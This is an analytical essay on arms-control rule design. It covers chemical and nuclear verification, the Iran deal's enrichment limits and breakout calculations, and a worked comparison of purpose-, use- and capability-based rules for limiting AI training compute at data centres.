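The tonnage thresholds assume that dangerous production looks like ordinary industry, with large plants that make a lot of chemicals, but new methods could weaken that assumption. At an October 2026 conference covered in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*, an American defence official, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, said that technologies including automated chemistry, 3D printing and highly capable AI are rapidly making chemical weapons easier to acquire. Her quoted remarks include no figures, so they are better evidence of official concern than of how much easier it has become to acquire these weapons.

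In November 2025 the OPCW's Director-General similarly warned that new technology lets people make and use toxic chemicals without verification by his staff. An OPCW working group has since reported on AI, including its use in automated and remote laboratories. A laboratory that produced a few kilograms of an unlisted poison would be far below every threshold in the fourth category.

The ban doesn't need to change, because the general purpose criterion applies to a toxic chemical however it is made, but the declaration rules depend on how industry works. Lower thresholds would cover some smaller plants, but would also add thousands more harmless ones to the register. Inspectors reach only about 4 per cent of eligible sites a year. Britain has called on the parties to update verification for new technology, including at their next review conference, in 2028.

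## Nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran deal

A uranium enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel is most of the way to making weapons material, and its owner can finish by putting the fuel through the same kind of machine again. A pesticide company, by contrast, would have to change its ingredients and rearrange its reactors to make nerve agent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 nevertheless lets countries without nuclear weapons run enrichment plants under inspection. In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to a deal that also limited what Iran's plants could do.

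### From reactor fuel to weapons material

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in fast cylinders called centrifuges, which partly separate the two kinds of atom. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium very little, so engineers connect many of them in groups called cascades. Power reactors usually need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

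The early stages take most of the work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. The table starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of which are uranium-235, and assumes that the plant loses none of those seven.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left | Unwanted atoms left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 993 |
| 3.67% (reactor fuel) | 191 | 184 |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 35 | 28 |
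| 60% | 12 | 5 |
| 90% (weapons) | 8 | 1 |

An enrichment plant has removed four fifths of the unwanted uranium-238 atoms by the time it has made reactor fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

### What the treaty bans and what it permits

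Under Article II of the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires these countries to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), does not limit centrifuge numbers, enrichment levels or stockpile sizes. A country could enrich uranium to 90 per cent for a research reactor and stay within the treaty, as long as it declared the material and let inspectors check it.

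The ban therefore depends on purpose, and it is narrower than a ban on all military uses. A country can withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine after making an arrangement with the IAEA, according to the agency's safeguards glossary.

Inspectors can apply the ban without knowing a government's intentions, however. The IAEA defines diversion as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make weapons or "for purposes unknown", so a country can't defend itself by leaving its purpose unexplained. The agency plans its inspections by working out each technically plausible way a country could obtain material for a bomb, and its glossary specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the country intends to do so.

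### "Especially designed or prepared"

Article III(2) bars exporters from supplying a country that has no nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce enriched uranium or plutonium, unless the material will be under inspection.

The treaty doesn't define the phrase, so supplier countries met between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a meaning. The resulting Zangger Committee maintains a Trigger List of equipment and materials, so called because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for inspections. The committee describes its decisions as not legally binding, but the list lets an exporter look up an item instead of arguing over an adverb, as the negotiators of the blinding-laser protocol had to. The word "prepared" seems to extend the rule to ordinary parts that someone has adapted for nuclear work.

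This wording suits centrifuges, which have few other uses, but not flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes and can make either centrifuge rotors or aircraft parts. Suppliers therefore list such goods separately. IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011), which contains the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, refers exporters to a second part for dual-use equipment. An early version of that part, IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Material and Related Technology*, covers goods that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to uninspected fuel production.

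The suppliers use design to identify equipment that always requires inspections, and potential use to identify other goods that deserve a closer look. If they had put both kinds of goods on the Trigger List, a carmaker buying a machine tool might have had to accept nuclear inspections.

### The limits in the Iran deal

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, repeats the treaty's ban on weapons. In the preface, reprinted in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), Iran promises never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The deal also limits the capability of Iran's plants, whatever Iran intends to use them for. The table lists the main limits from *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear terms, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

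| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type (IR-1) | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Fordow plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | New design of at most 20 megawatts, and all spent fuel leaves Iran | Life of the reactor for spent fuel |
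| Hot cells | Under 6 cubic metres, unless the parties approve a larger one | 15 years |

These cuts were large. Before them, according to *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a Harvard guide to the deal, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them enriching uranium, and nearly 12 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in various chemical forms.

The limit on types matters as much as the limit on numbers, because Iran's IR-2m centrifuge does about five times as much enrichment work as an IR-1. Iran could still test newer models, but for 10 years it had to connect the test cascades of its two most advanced types with welded pipes that mixed the enriched uranium back into the depleted uranium. This let its engineers measure how well the machines worked without accumulating enriched uranium.

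The deal let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, some of them for making medical and industrial isotopes. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, warned that centrifuges used for xenon could return to enriching uranium fairly easily, while contamination would make this harder for those used for zinc or molybdenum. A promise to make medical isotopes would therefore have been weak protection on its own. The deal also required Iran to remove uranium pipework and admit inspectors daily if they asked.

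The limits on Arak and on hot cells concern plutonium, the other main bomb material. Reactors create plutonium in their fuel, and engineers can separate it in hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Companies also use hot cells to prepare medical isotopes for hospitals, so the deal restricted the cells' size instead of banning them.

At Arak, Iran had to fill the openings of the unfinished reactor's core vessel with concrete and build a different core. According to the new design, the reactor would produce about 1.1 kg of plutonium in each 250-day cycle, of a quality poorly suited to weapons. The IAEA assumes that a bomb needs 8 kg, which the reactor would take about five years to produce. The spent fuel would normally leave the country within a year of coming out of the reactor.

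### Section T and equipment "suitable for" a bomb

Section T of the annex covers the design of a nuclear bomb. It bans outright simulating nuclear explosive devices on computers and working on neutron sources driven by explosives, but it allows exceptions for equipment with other uses. Iran may not design, acquire or use "multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for a nuclear explosive device" unless they are "approved by the Joint Commission for non-nuclear purposes and subject to monitoring". The same exception applies to certain very fast cameras and X-ray machines that can record an explosion. The Joint Commission is the body in which Iran and the other parties oversaw the deal.

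The phrase "suitable for" makes this a capability-based rule. The ban applies even to a laboratory that wants a fast camera to study mining explosives, though the laboratory can ask for approval. The ABM Treaty's exemption for satellite-tracking radars required no approval. Under Section T, a missing approval is evidence of a violation even if nobody can prove what the camera was for.

Section T's wording is still open to dispute because it gives no shutter speed or other measurement at which a camera becomes suitable for bomb development. It also includes no method for inspectors to find unreported equipment. Section T has no expiry date, unlike most of the limits on enrichment.

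### How the limits added up to a year

The Obama administration chose the limits on enrichment based on Iran's breakout time, which in nuclear policy usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more. An American fact sheet quoted by RFE/RL in April 2015 gave the existing breakout time as two to three months.

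Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Starting from natural uranium, a bomb takes about 5,000 SWU by Heinonen's estimate, and an IR-1 supplies between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Uranium that is already partly enriched reduces the work that remains:

breakout time = (SWU for one bomb − SWU already in the stockpile) ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 4.7 SWU per kilogram, the figure used by strategicsimplicity, in *Coming Up Short*, it represents about 950 SWU of finished work. The deal's limits therefore give

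(5,000 − 950) ÷ (5,060 × 1) ≈ 0.80 years, or about 10 months

(5,000 − 950) ÷ (5,060 × 0.75) ≈ 1.07 years, or about 13 months

The official estimate of a year lies between the two. Heinonen's estimates for larger numbers of IR-1s show how much the stockpile matters.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Starting from natural uranium | Using a large stock at 3.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (those running before the deal) | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
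| 18,000 (all those installed) | About 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |

A negotiator could trade one limit against another, for example by accepting more centrifuges in return for a smaller stockpile. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates that a bomb would theoretically require 1,053 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to about 3.5 per cent. Iran had about eight times that amount in November 2015, and the deal allowed it less than a third of the amount needed for a bomb.

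The calculation depends on whether Iran would reinstall the centrifuges it had removed, which it could store at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* reports that the American estimate assumed Iran would not reinstall about 1,000 stored IR-2ms. At 5 SWU each, those machines would have roughly doubled Iran's capacity and cut the time calculated above to about five months, plus the time needed to install them. This was a weakness in the design, because seals and cameras could reveal that Iran was taking the machines out of storage but couldn't stop it. Destroying them would have made the one-year estimate much more reliable.

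Other assumptions make the estimate too short. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon, which former American officials thought might take another year. The Arms Control Association also doubts that a government would risk war for a single untested bomb, and building several would take longer. It points out that every country has a breakout time, which measures its capability, not its intent. The one-year target helped negotiators judge whether a concession on one limit had to be offset elsewhere, but it was a poor forecast of what Iran would do.

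### Timely detection

A long breakout time helps only if someone notices the attempt. Under NPT safeguards agreements, the inspectors' objective is "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

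Whether detection is timely depends on how quickly the material could be made into a weapon. The IAEA estimates how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as pure oxides or other compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
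| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these figures. An annual inspection might be enough for natural uranium but would be nearly useless for bomb-grade metal. The deal kept Iran's uranium in the slowest category by capping its enrichment at 3.67 per cent.

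Governments also need time to respond after a breakout is detected. Heinonen thought the IAEA would notice an open breakout within about two weeks and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid what it was doing, inspectors might have to rely on traces of uranium collected from surfaces. The laboratory results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples at least another month. That would use up a three-month breakout time but leave about nine months of a one-year breakout time for diplomacy, sanctions or force. The deal sped up detection with daily access to Natanz and instruments that measured enrichment continuously.

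JINSA (2022), a think tank critical of the deal, argues that a breakout time below two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect and stop an attempt. Any capability limit justified by breakout time must rest on an estimate of how long detection and response would take, including the time governments spend disagreeing. The six years of argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar suggest that the estimate should allow ample time for disagreement.

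### The objection that the limits expired

Many critics objected more to the limits' end dates than to the limits themselves. After year 10 Iran could start replacing its IR-1s with better machines, and after year 15 all the physical limits on enrichment would lapse. The Harvard guide's contributors gave estimates of breakout time in year 15 ranging from a few weeks to two or three months. BICOM, a pro-Israel advocacy group in Britain, said breakout time would eventually fall almost to zero.

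According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, Iran would need 13 times its permitted enrichment capacity, or about 66,000 IR-1 centrifuges, to break out within four weeks with its uranium stockpile still at 300 kg. About 13,000 IR-2m centrifuges would provide the same capacity, so progress in centrifuge design could matter more than the number of machines.

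Supporters replied that Iran could have expanded much sooner without a deal, perhaps reaching a breakout time of weeks or days. Some obligations also lasted longer than the limits on enrichment. Inspectors were to track the main moving parts of centrifuges for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25, and Iran's promise not to build weapons was permanent.

The critics were right that Iran would eventually have had a large enrichment industry, restrained only by a purpose-based ban and inspections. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* emphasises that the deal's text expected Iran's programme to grow into a commercial one. But this is an argument for longer limits, which Iran might not have accepted. Fifteen years of known limits had some value even for a government that expected trouble once they ended.

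### Secret plants

Analysts usually calculate breakout time for declared plants, where inspectors are most likely to notice a violation. Heinonen considered a secret plant the hardest violation to detect, and Iran might have supplied such a plant with partly enriched uranium from a declared site. He listed several programmes that had surprised outsiders, including a Syrian reactor and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant.

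The deal guarded against secret enrichment plants by monitoring the supply chain. Such a plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors watched the ore concentrate, the rotor tubes and the machines that make the tubes. To evade them, Iran would have had to hide a whole chain of facilities, each of which would have increased the risk of discovery. According to Defense One, a breakout using only secret sites would also take much longer.

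If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it could request access after giving Iran its reasons. The two sides had 14 days to agree on a solution. The Joint Commission then had 7 days to advise on one, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran had 3 more days to comply. These 24 days were tolerable for an enrichment plant, which leaves uranium traces that are hard to clean up completely, but far less suitable for the computer models banned by Section T, which someone could delete in a few hours.

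### The claim to a right to enrich

Iran has long argued that the NPT gives it a right to enrich uranium. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop the research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination". Producing fuel is an ordinary part of producing nuclear energy, and several countries without nuclear weapons do it. Without enrichment, Iran would depend on foreign suppliers who might refuse to sell it fuel.

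The United States has rejected this reading. Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, and it requires countries to exercise the right in a way that complies with the ban on weapons. A country can also run reactors on imported fuel, as Iran does at its Bushehr power plant. Heinonen thought Iran's nuclear infrastructure was much larger than it needed, which makes the claim to a peaceful purpose less convincing. However, a country that distrusts its suppliers might reasonably want some spare capacity.

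The treaty's text supports Iran's view that civilian enrichment isn't forbidden. It gives much weaker support to the claim that other countries can't ask Iran to accept limits, because a country may agree to do less than a treaty allows. The deal left the legal question open. Iran kept a working enrichment plant, the other parties obtained limits on it, and the annex describes Iran's longer-term enrichment plan as "voluntary commitments". Governments will probably make similar claims about any technology with large civilian benefits, and a limit that lets them keep some of the technology is easier to accept than a ban.

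### What happened to the limits after 2018

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran was still fully implementing the deal in January 2019, when the US director of national intelligence again put breakout time at about a year. Iran began exceeding the limits in May 2019. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, and estimates of breakout time had fallen to between three and six months.

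Iran notified the IAEA of these steps in advance, and inspectors reported them. The association interpreted them as pressure on the other parties to provide sanctions relief, and noted that Iran had offered to reverse them. The limits therefore worked as intended while Iran observed them, and inspections showed when it stopped.

The American withdrawal was a political decision, and a different limit on the number of centrifuges might not have prevented it. But the deal's design contributed to what followed. Its expiry dates gave opponents one of their main arguments, and the Institute for Science and International Security notes that Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges relatively quickly after 2018. Iran's capacity would have recovered more slowly if it had destroyed them.

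The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to 10 weapons after further enrichment. The deal would have banned any such stock until 2031, so the stock shows what Iran could do without the limits. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States joined in and struck the plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The deal formally ended in October 2025, and a second war began on February 28, 2026.

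Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the first attacks, although they visited Bushehr in September 2026. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing began.

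Iran's reasons for refusing access have more to do with the war than with how many centrifuges it may run. On November 15, 2026, a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the IAEA wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Coe and Vaynman warn that inspections can expose a country to attack. For Iran that risk is no longer hypothetical, though it may have other motives for keeping inspectors out.

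Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that a lack of verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted nuclear material. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But outsiders don't know how much uranium or how many working centrifuges Iran has left, so they can no longer calculate its breakout time with any confidence.

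## One data centre judged under four rules

Suppose the chatbot company has finished its data centre, which holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. Its engineers built it for inference but joined the chips with a network fast enough for training. The company may have had innocent reasons, since a fast network also helps it serve very large models and makes the site easier to rent out. Globaia, which republishes data from the research group Epoch AI, lists a real Atlanta site of similar size where Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older chips.

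The table gives a simple version of each kind of rule.

| Rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose-based | Nobody may build or run a facility designed or intended for training above 10^24 FLOP. |
| Use-based | Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, wherever the chips are. |
| Capability-based ban | Nobody may own a cluster of more than 100 H100-equivalents. |
| Two-part | Owners must declare clusters of more than 100 H100-equivalents and accept monitoring, and nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP. |

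The limit of 100 is only for illustration. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16.

### How quickly the site could break a training limit

Under the draft's formula, the chatbot company's site would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. This is half the time it would need at 16-bit precision.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What inspectors would need |
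|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | A visit every three months, which leaves at least 25 days to respond |
| 1,000 | 12 days | A visit every week, which leaves at least four days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Continuous monitoring, since a daily visit might leave only four hours |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A physical limit or an automatic cut-off, since people could hardly respond in time |

Surprise visits don't help much at the larger sizes. Inspectors who came to the chatbot company's site once a month at a random time would have about a 4 per cent chance of arriving during the run. Inspectors who came later might find traces of it, but the company would already have the model and could have copied it elsewhere.

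The largest sites are far faster than the chatbot company's, which would need 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them could train one model together, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 11 minutes, 10^26 in 19 hours and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 in eight days. A government that wants to rely on occasional visits therefore has to either allow larger training runs or keep sites small.

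The formula leaves out much of the work. Before a run, developers have to collect and clean data, write the code and test it on smaller models. They also need experienced staff and a network that can keep thousands of chips working together without long interruptions. A run of 10^24 FLOP might also be hard to divide efficiently among 100,000 chips, so it would probably take longer than three hours.

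For a newcomer, these steps could add months to the breakout time, but a company that develops chatbots may already have the staff, data and code. It could prepare lawfully, or at another site, so inspectors who watched only the chips might see nothing until the last 28 hours. It also may not need a new model. This site could reach the draft's limit on further training of an existing model, 10^23 FLOP, in less than three hours.

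### What each rule would mean for the company

| Rule | Is the site covered? | What an inspector must establish | What the owner may do | Where a violation would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based | Probably not | What the owner built the site for or intends to do there | Run the chatbot without declaring the site | Plans, contracts, testimony from staff |
| Use-based | Only a large training run is | That a run took place and exceeded 10^24 FLOP | Anything else, including smaller runs | Chip records, power readings, the finished model |
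| Capability-based ban | Yes | How many chips there are and how fast they are | Close the site or cut it to 100 H100-equivalents | The presence of the chips |
| Two-part | Yes | That the declaration is complete and the declared work accounts for the chips' time | Run the chatbot and do smaller training runs, under monitoring | Undeclared chips, unexplained chip-hours, refused access |

The purpose-based verdict is the least certain. The fast network is some evidence that the company planned to train models, but the company could show its customer contracts, and an inspector would have to decide which evidence was stronger. Outsiders would struggle even to begin this inquiry. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that Epoch sometimes can't tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it each customer uses, because companies often keep these arrangements secret.

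### Why regulate by purpose?

The argument for a purpose-based rule has two premises. The first is that training creates the dangerous model, while serving an existing one is fairly safe. The second is that engineers design training sites differently and leave documents that show the difference. If both are true, a government can identify the dangerous sites from their plans and avoid restricting the others.

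The second premise is false for the chatbot company's site, which serves customers like an inference site but has the kind of network used for training. People also couldn't tell from the company's plans whether the site's purpose would change later.

A defender of the purpose-based rule could add a requirement that owners report any change of purpose and a presumption that a site with a fast network is for training. The presumption would help a great deal, but it relies on treating what the hardware can do as proof of what the owner intends. With enough such presumptions, the rule becomes a capability-based rule whose application owners can contest.

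### Why regulate by use?

A use-based rule targets the harm more directly. A prohibited model can't exist until someone trains it, so a ban on large training runs prohibits only what governments fear and leaves the company free to buy any network it likes.

However, a use-based rule works only if someone notices the run, and the Oxford Martin School judges that governments can't yet verify rules on data-centre computations. Until they can, the rule depends heavily on informants and on what the developer does with the model.

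This weakness matters less within one country. A company usually trains a model to sell it, so customers and competitors will see the result, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. Employees can report a violation without fearing a charge of treason. A government that trained a model for its own intelligence agency would give outsiders none of these ways to discover a violation. A use-based rule could therefore be adequate for domestic companies but inadequate between rival countries.

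### Why ban capable sites?

Supporters of a ban can argue that any owner of 10,000 fast, well-connected chips could break the training limit in 28 hours. Governments are unlikely to detect the run, agree on what it is and stop it within a day. Supporters conclude that nobody should own such a site if a single violation could be catastrophic.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing short of removing the chips would slow the run enough. But slow links between small groups of chips would lengthen the run from hours to months while the chatbot kept running. The ban would also close most of the AI industry and many scientific computing centres, because nearly all AI computing is in clusters of more than 100 H100-equivalents.

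Supporters of the ban can reply that an owner can replace slow cables, whereas a country without chips would first have to make or smuggle some, which would give more warning. Scher and colleagues gave up that extra warning because they expect monitoring and enforcement to work. The ban therefore appeals most to people who fear that one violation could cause a catastrophe and who also doubt that governments would act on an alarm.

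### Why separate declaration from prohibition?

The two-part rule relies on capability being a good test of where to inspect but a poor test of what to prohibit. Inspectors can establish capability by counting chips, but capability alone harms nobody, and many capable sites do useful work.

The company still has 10,000 fast chips under this rule. If a power meter detects training within the first hour, inspectors have 27 hours to check the alarm and persuade someone to stop the run. If they are wrong, they will have shut down a popular service. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so a government breaking the rule could block a collective response.

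A two-part rule can address this by setting stricter conditions where a run would be faster. A site that needs four months for a run could be visited every quarter. One that needs 28 hours would have to keep the links between its groups of chips slow, or accept a device that automatically cuts the power when monitoring fails. The chatbot company would lose its fast network but could stay in business. The rule would also depend on devices that engineers haven't yet shown to work against a hostile government. Without them, a declaration requirement would give little protection at the largest sites.

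### Five changes to the site

Each row below changes one feature of the example and gives the likely result under each rule.

| Site | Purpose-based | Use-based | Capability-based ban | Two-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network between groups of 64 chips | Not covered | Large runs banned | Closed, unless the limit applies to each group | Declared, with lighter monitoring |
| Weather-research supercomputer | Not covered | Large runs banned | Closed | Declared, and forecasting continues |
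| Former training site | Covered if the rule counts past use | Large runs banned | Closed | Declared, with closer monitoring |
| Military site | Not covered if its stated purpose is true | Large runs banned, but hard to detect | Closed | Declared, with restricted access |
| Twelve sites with 80 chips each, under one owner | Depends on the owner's plan | Large runs banned, even across sites | Covered only if the rule adds the sites together | Covered only if the rule adds the sites together |

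**Slow network.** A group of 64 chips would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP. The site would still stay on the register under the draft treaty, which counts chips in one place as a cluster however they are connected. That seems right for a declaration requirement but would be harsh in a ban. Epoch AI notes that some real clusters lack the network needed for the most demanding AI work.

**Weather research.** Epoch AI also says that many clusters exist for work unrelated to AI, even though their chips could run AI. A purpose-based rule works best for a genuine weather centre because it doesn't restrict it. But forecasters also train AI models, so the centre's purpose may be less clear than its name suggests.

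A former training site may still have its staff, code, data and partly trained models, so the preparation that the formula leaves out may already be complete. Scher and colleagues suggest that such sites might need greater monitoring. A purpose-based rule based only on present intentions would release the site as soon as the owner announced a new business, whereas one modelled on the chemical weapons definition would keep it covered because of its past.

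**Military site.** Secrecy would make the owner's purpose hard to check and would limit what inspectors could see. Oxford Martin School's best practices for verification include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An army could then run most of its AI work in a building open to inspectors, although it may not want its most secret work there.

**Several small sites.** Each 80-chip site would need 146 days to reach the training limit, but all 12 could reach it in 12 days if they worked together efficiently. *Data Centers 2026*, from Data Center Richness, describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus. One of the Oxford Martin School's pessimistic assumptions is that such training will lose little efficiency. The draft treaty's ban on combining small undeclared groups also covers moving chips among sites to defeat monitoring.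 Inspectors could enforce the ban only if they knew about sites that do not have to be declared.

### How many sites would a threshold cover?

Nobody has a complete list of AI clusters, so any count is an estimate. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had identified 99 AI data centres, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. It estimates that these sites hold 45 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. Most are in the United States. Epoch AI warns that many smaller sites, below 100 megawatts, could add up to a significant amount.

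The 99 sites have about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming roughly 1,000 per megawatt, slightly less than at the five largest sites. If the 99 sites hold 45 per cent of the world's capacity, the world total is about 35 million. The plausible range for that share gives a total of 20 to 52 million. In January, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's total as just over 15 million, so the middle estimate implies that capacity more than doubled during the year. That is fast growth, and the true total may be lower.

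The number of sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents depends on how this computing is divided. The five largest of the 99 listed sites hold nearly 5 million, which leaves an average of nearly 120,000 for the other 94. Perhaps half of the 99 exceed 100,000. The list misses some large sites, so 80 is a reasonable guess for the number worldwide.

Scher and colleagues estimate the number of smaller sites with a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold reduction in size multiplies the number of sites by a constant factor. They fitted it to the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The next table starts from 80 sites and uses factors of three and five.

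| Sites larger than | Estimated number worldwide | When the draft's timetable would register them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 80 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 240 to 400 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 to 2,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2,200 to 10,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5,200 to 36,000 | Year 2 |

These figures are rough, especially in the last two rows, but the estimated world total limits how far wrong they can be. If the number of sites rose tenfold with each tenfold reduction in size, sites below 100,000 H100-equivalents would together need about 70 million, twice that total. An older Epoch AI dataset gives some support for a count in the thousands, because it listed more than 500 clusters, including planned ones, while covering only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in March 2025.

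If the 80 largest sites average 220,000 H100-equivalents, sites above 10,000 hold between three quarters and nine tenths of all AI computing. An agreement could therefore bring most of the world's AI computing under monitoring by registering a few hundred sites, and the search for the rest would then last two years. Weekly visits to every site between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents would still mean roughly 25,000 to 83,000 visits a year, whereas chemical weapons inspectors made 200 industry visits in 2024. Resident inspectors or automatic sensors would therefore have to do most of the monitoring.

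### Comparing the errors and costs

A purpose-based rule would miss the most violations, because it gives inspectors no reason to watch a site like the chatbot company's. A use-based rule bans the right act, but inspectors may not detect it. The two rules with a capability test would also miss hidden sites. Epoch AI found its 99 sites without any right of entry, but it says Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill ten sites the size of the chatbot company's.

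The rules rank in the opposite order by how much they burden civilian computing. The chatbot company would lose its whole site under the ban but is almost unaffected by the purpose-based rule. The two-part rule would fall mostly on private companies, which own 80 per cent of AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's count for 2025. A few of them would handle much of the paperwork, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of that year, also by Epoch AI's estimate. A university with 150 chips would have a small share of the world's computing but might find the compliance costs harder to bear.

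The ban is surprisingly unintrusive because an inspector can enforce it by counting chips, without checking what they compute. Inspectors judging a facility's purpose may need business plans, customer contracts and interviews with staff, and enforcing a limit on use may expose the models themselves. The two-part rule requires both the chip count and the evidence of use, so the company would have to reveal more than under the ban, but it would keep its business.

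Capability also leaves less room for dispute than purpose, though "10,000 H100-equivalents" is less precise than it sounds. Epoch AI cautions that the H100-equivalent isn't a well-defined unit. A chip that matches an H100 at 16 bits but runs no faster at 8 bits counts as one H100-equivalent at 16 bits and half of one at 8 bits. The boundary of a site is open to argument too. Epoch AI's current list generally joins buildings less than 10 kilometres apart if they share an owner or operator, whereas *Inclusion* describes an older list that required a continuous campus. Two buildings five kilometres apart with the same owner could therefore be one site or two, depending on the list. Negotiators can settle such questions in an annex before anyone builds, which they can't do for a particular owner's intentions.

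None of the rules would last long without revision. Epoch AI equates 500,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips with about 1.3 million H100s, so one server rack with 72 GB200s is equivalent to roughly 180 H100s. That exceeds the limit of 100, and the rack could reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine weeks. A limit on training runs doesn't depend on the chip, but better algorithms weaken it. A purpose-based rule could keep its wording for decades, but its meaning would drift if it referred only to "very large" models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing used for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which amounts to a hundredfold increase in a little over three years.
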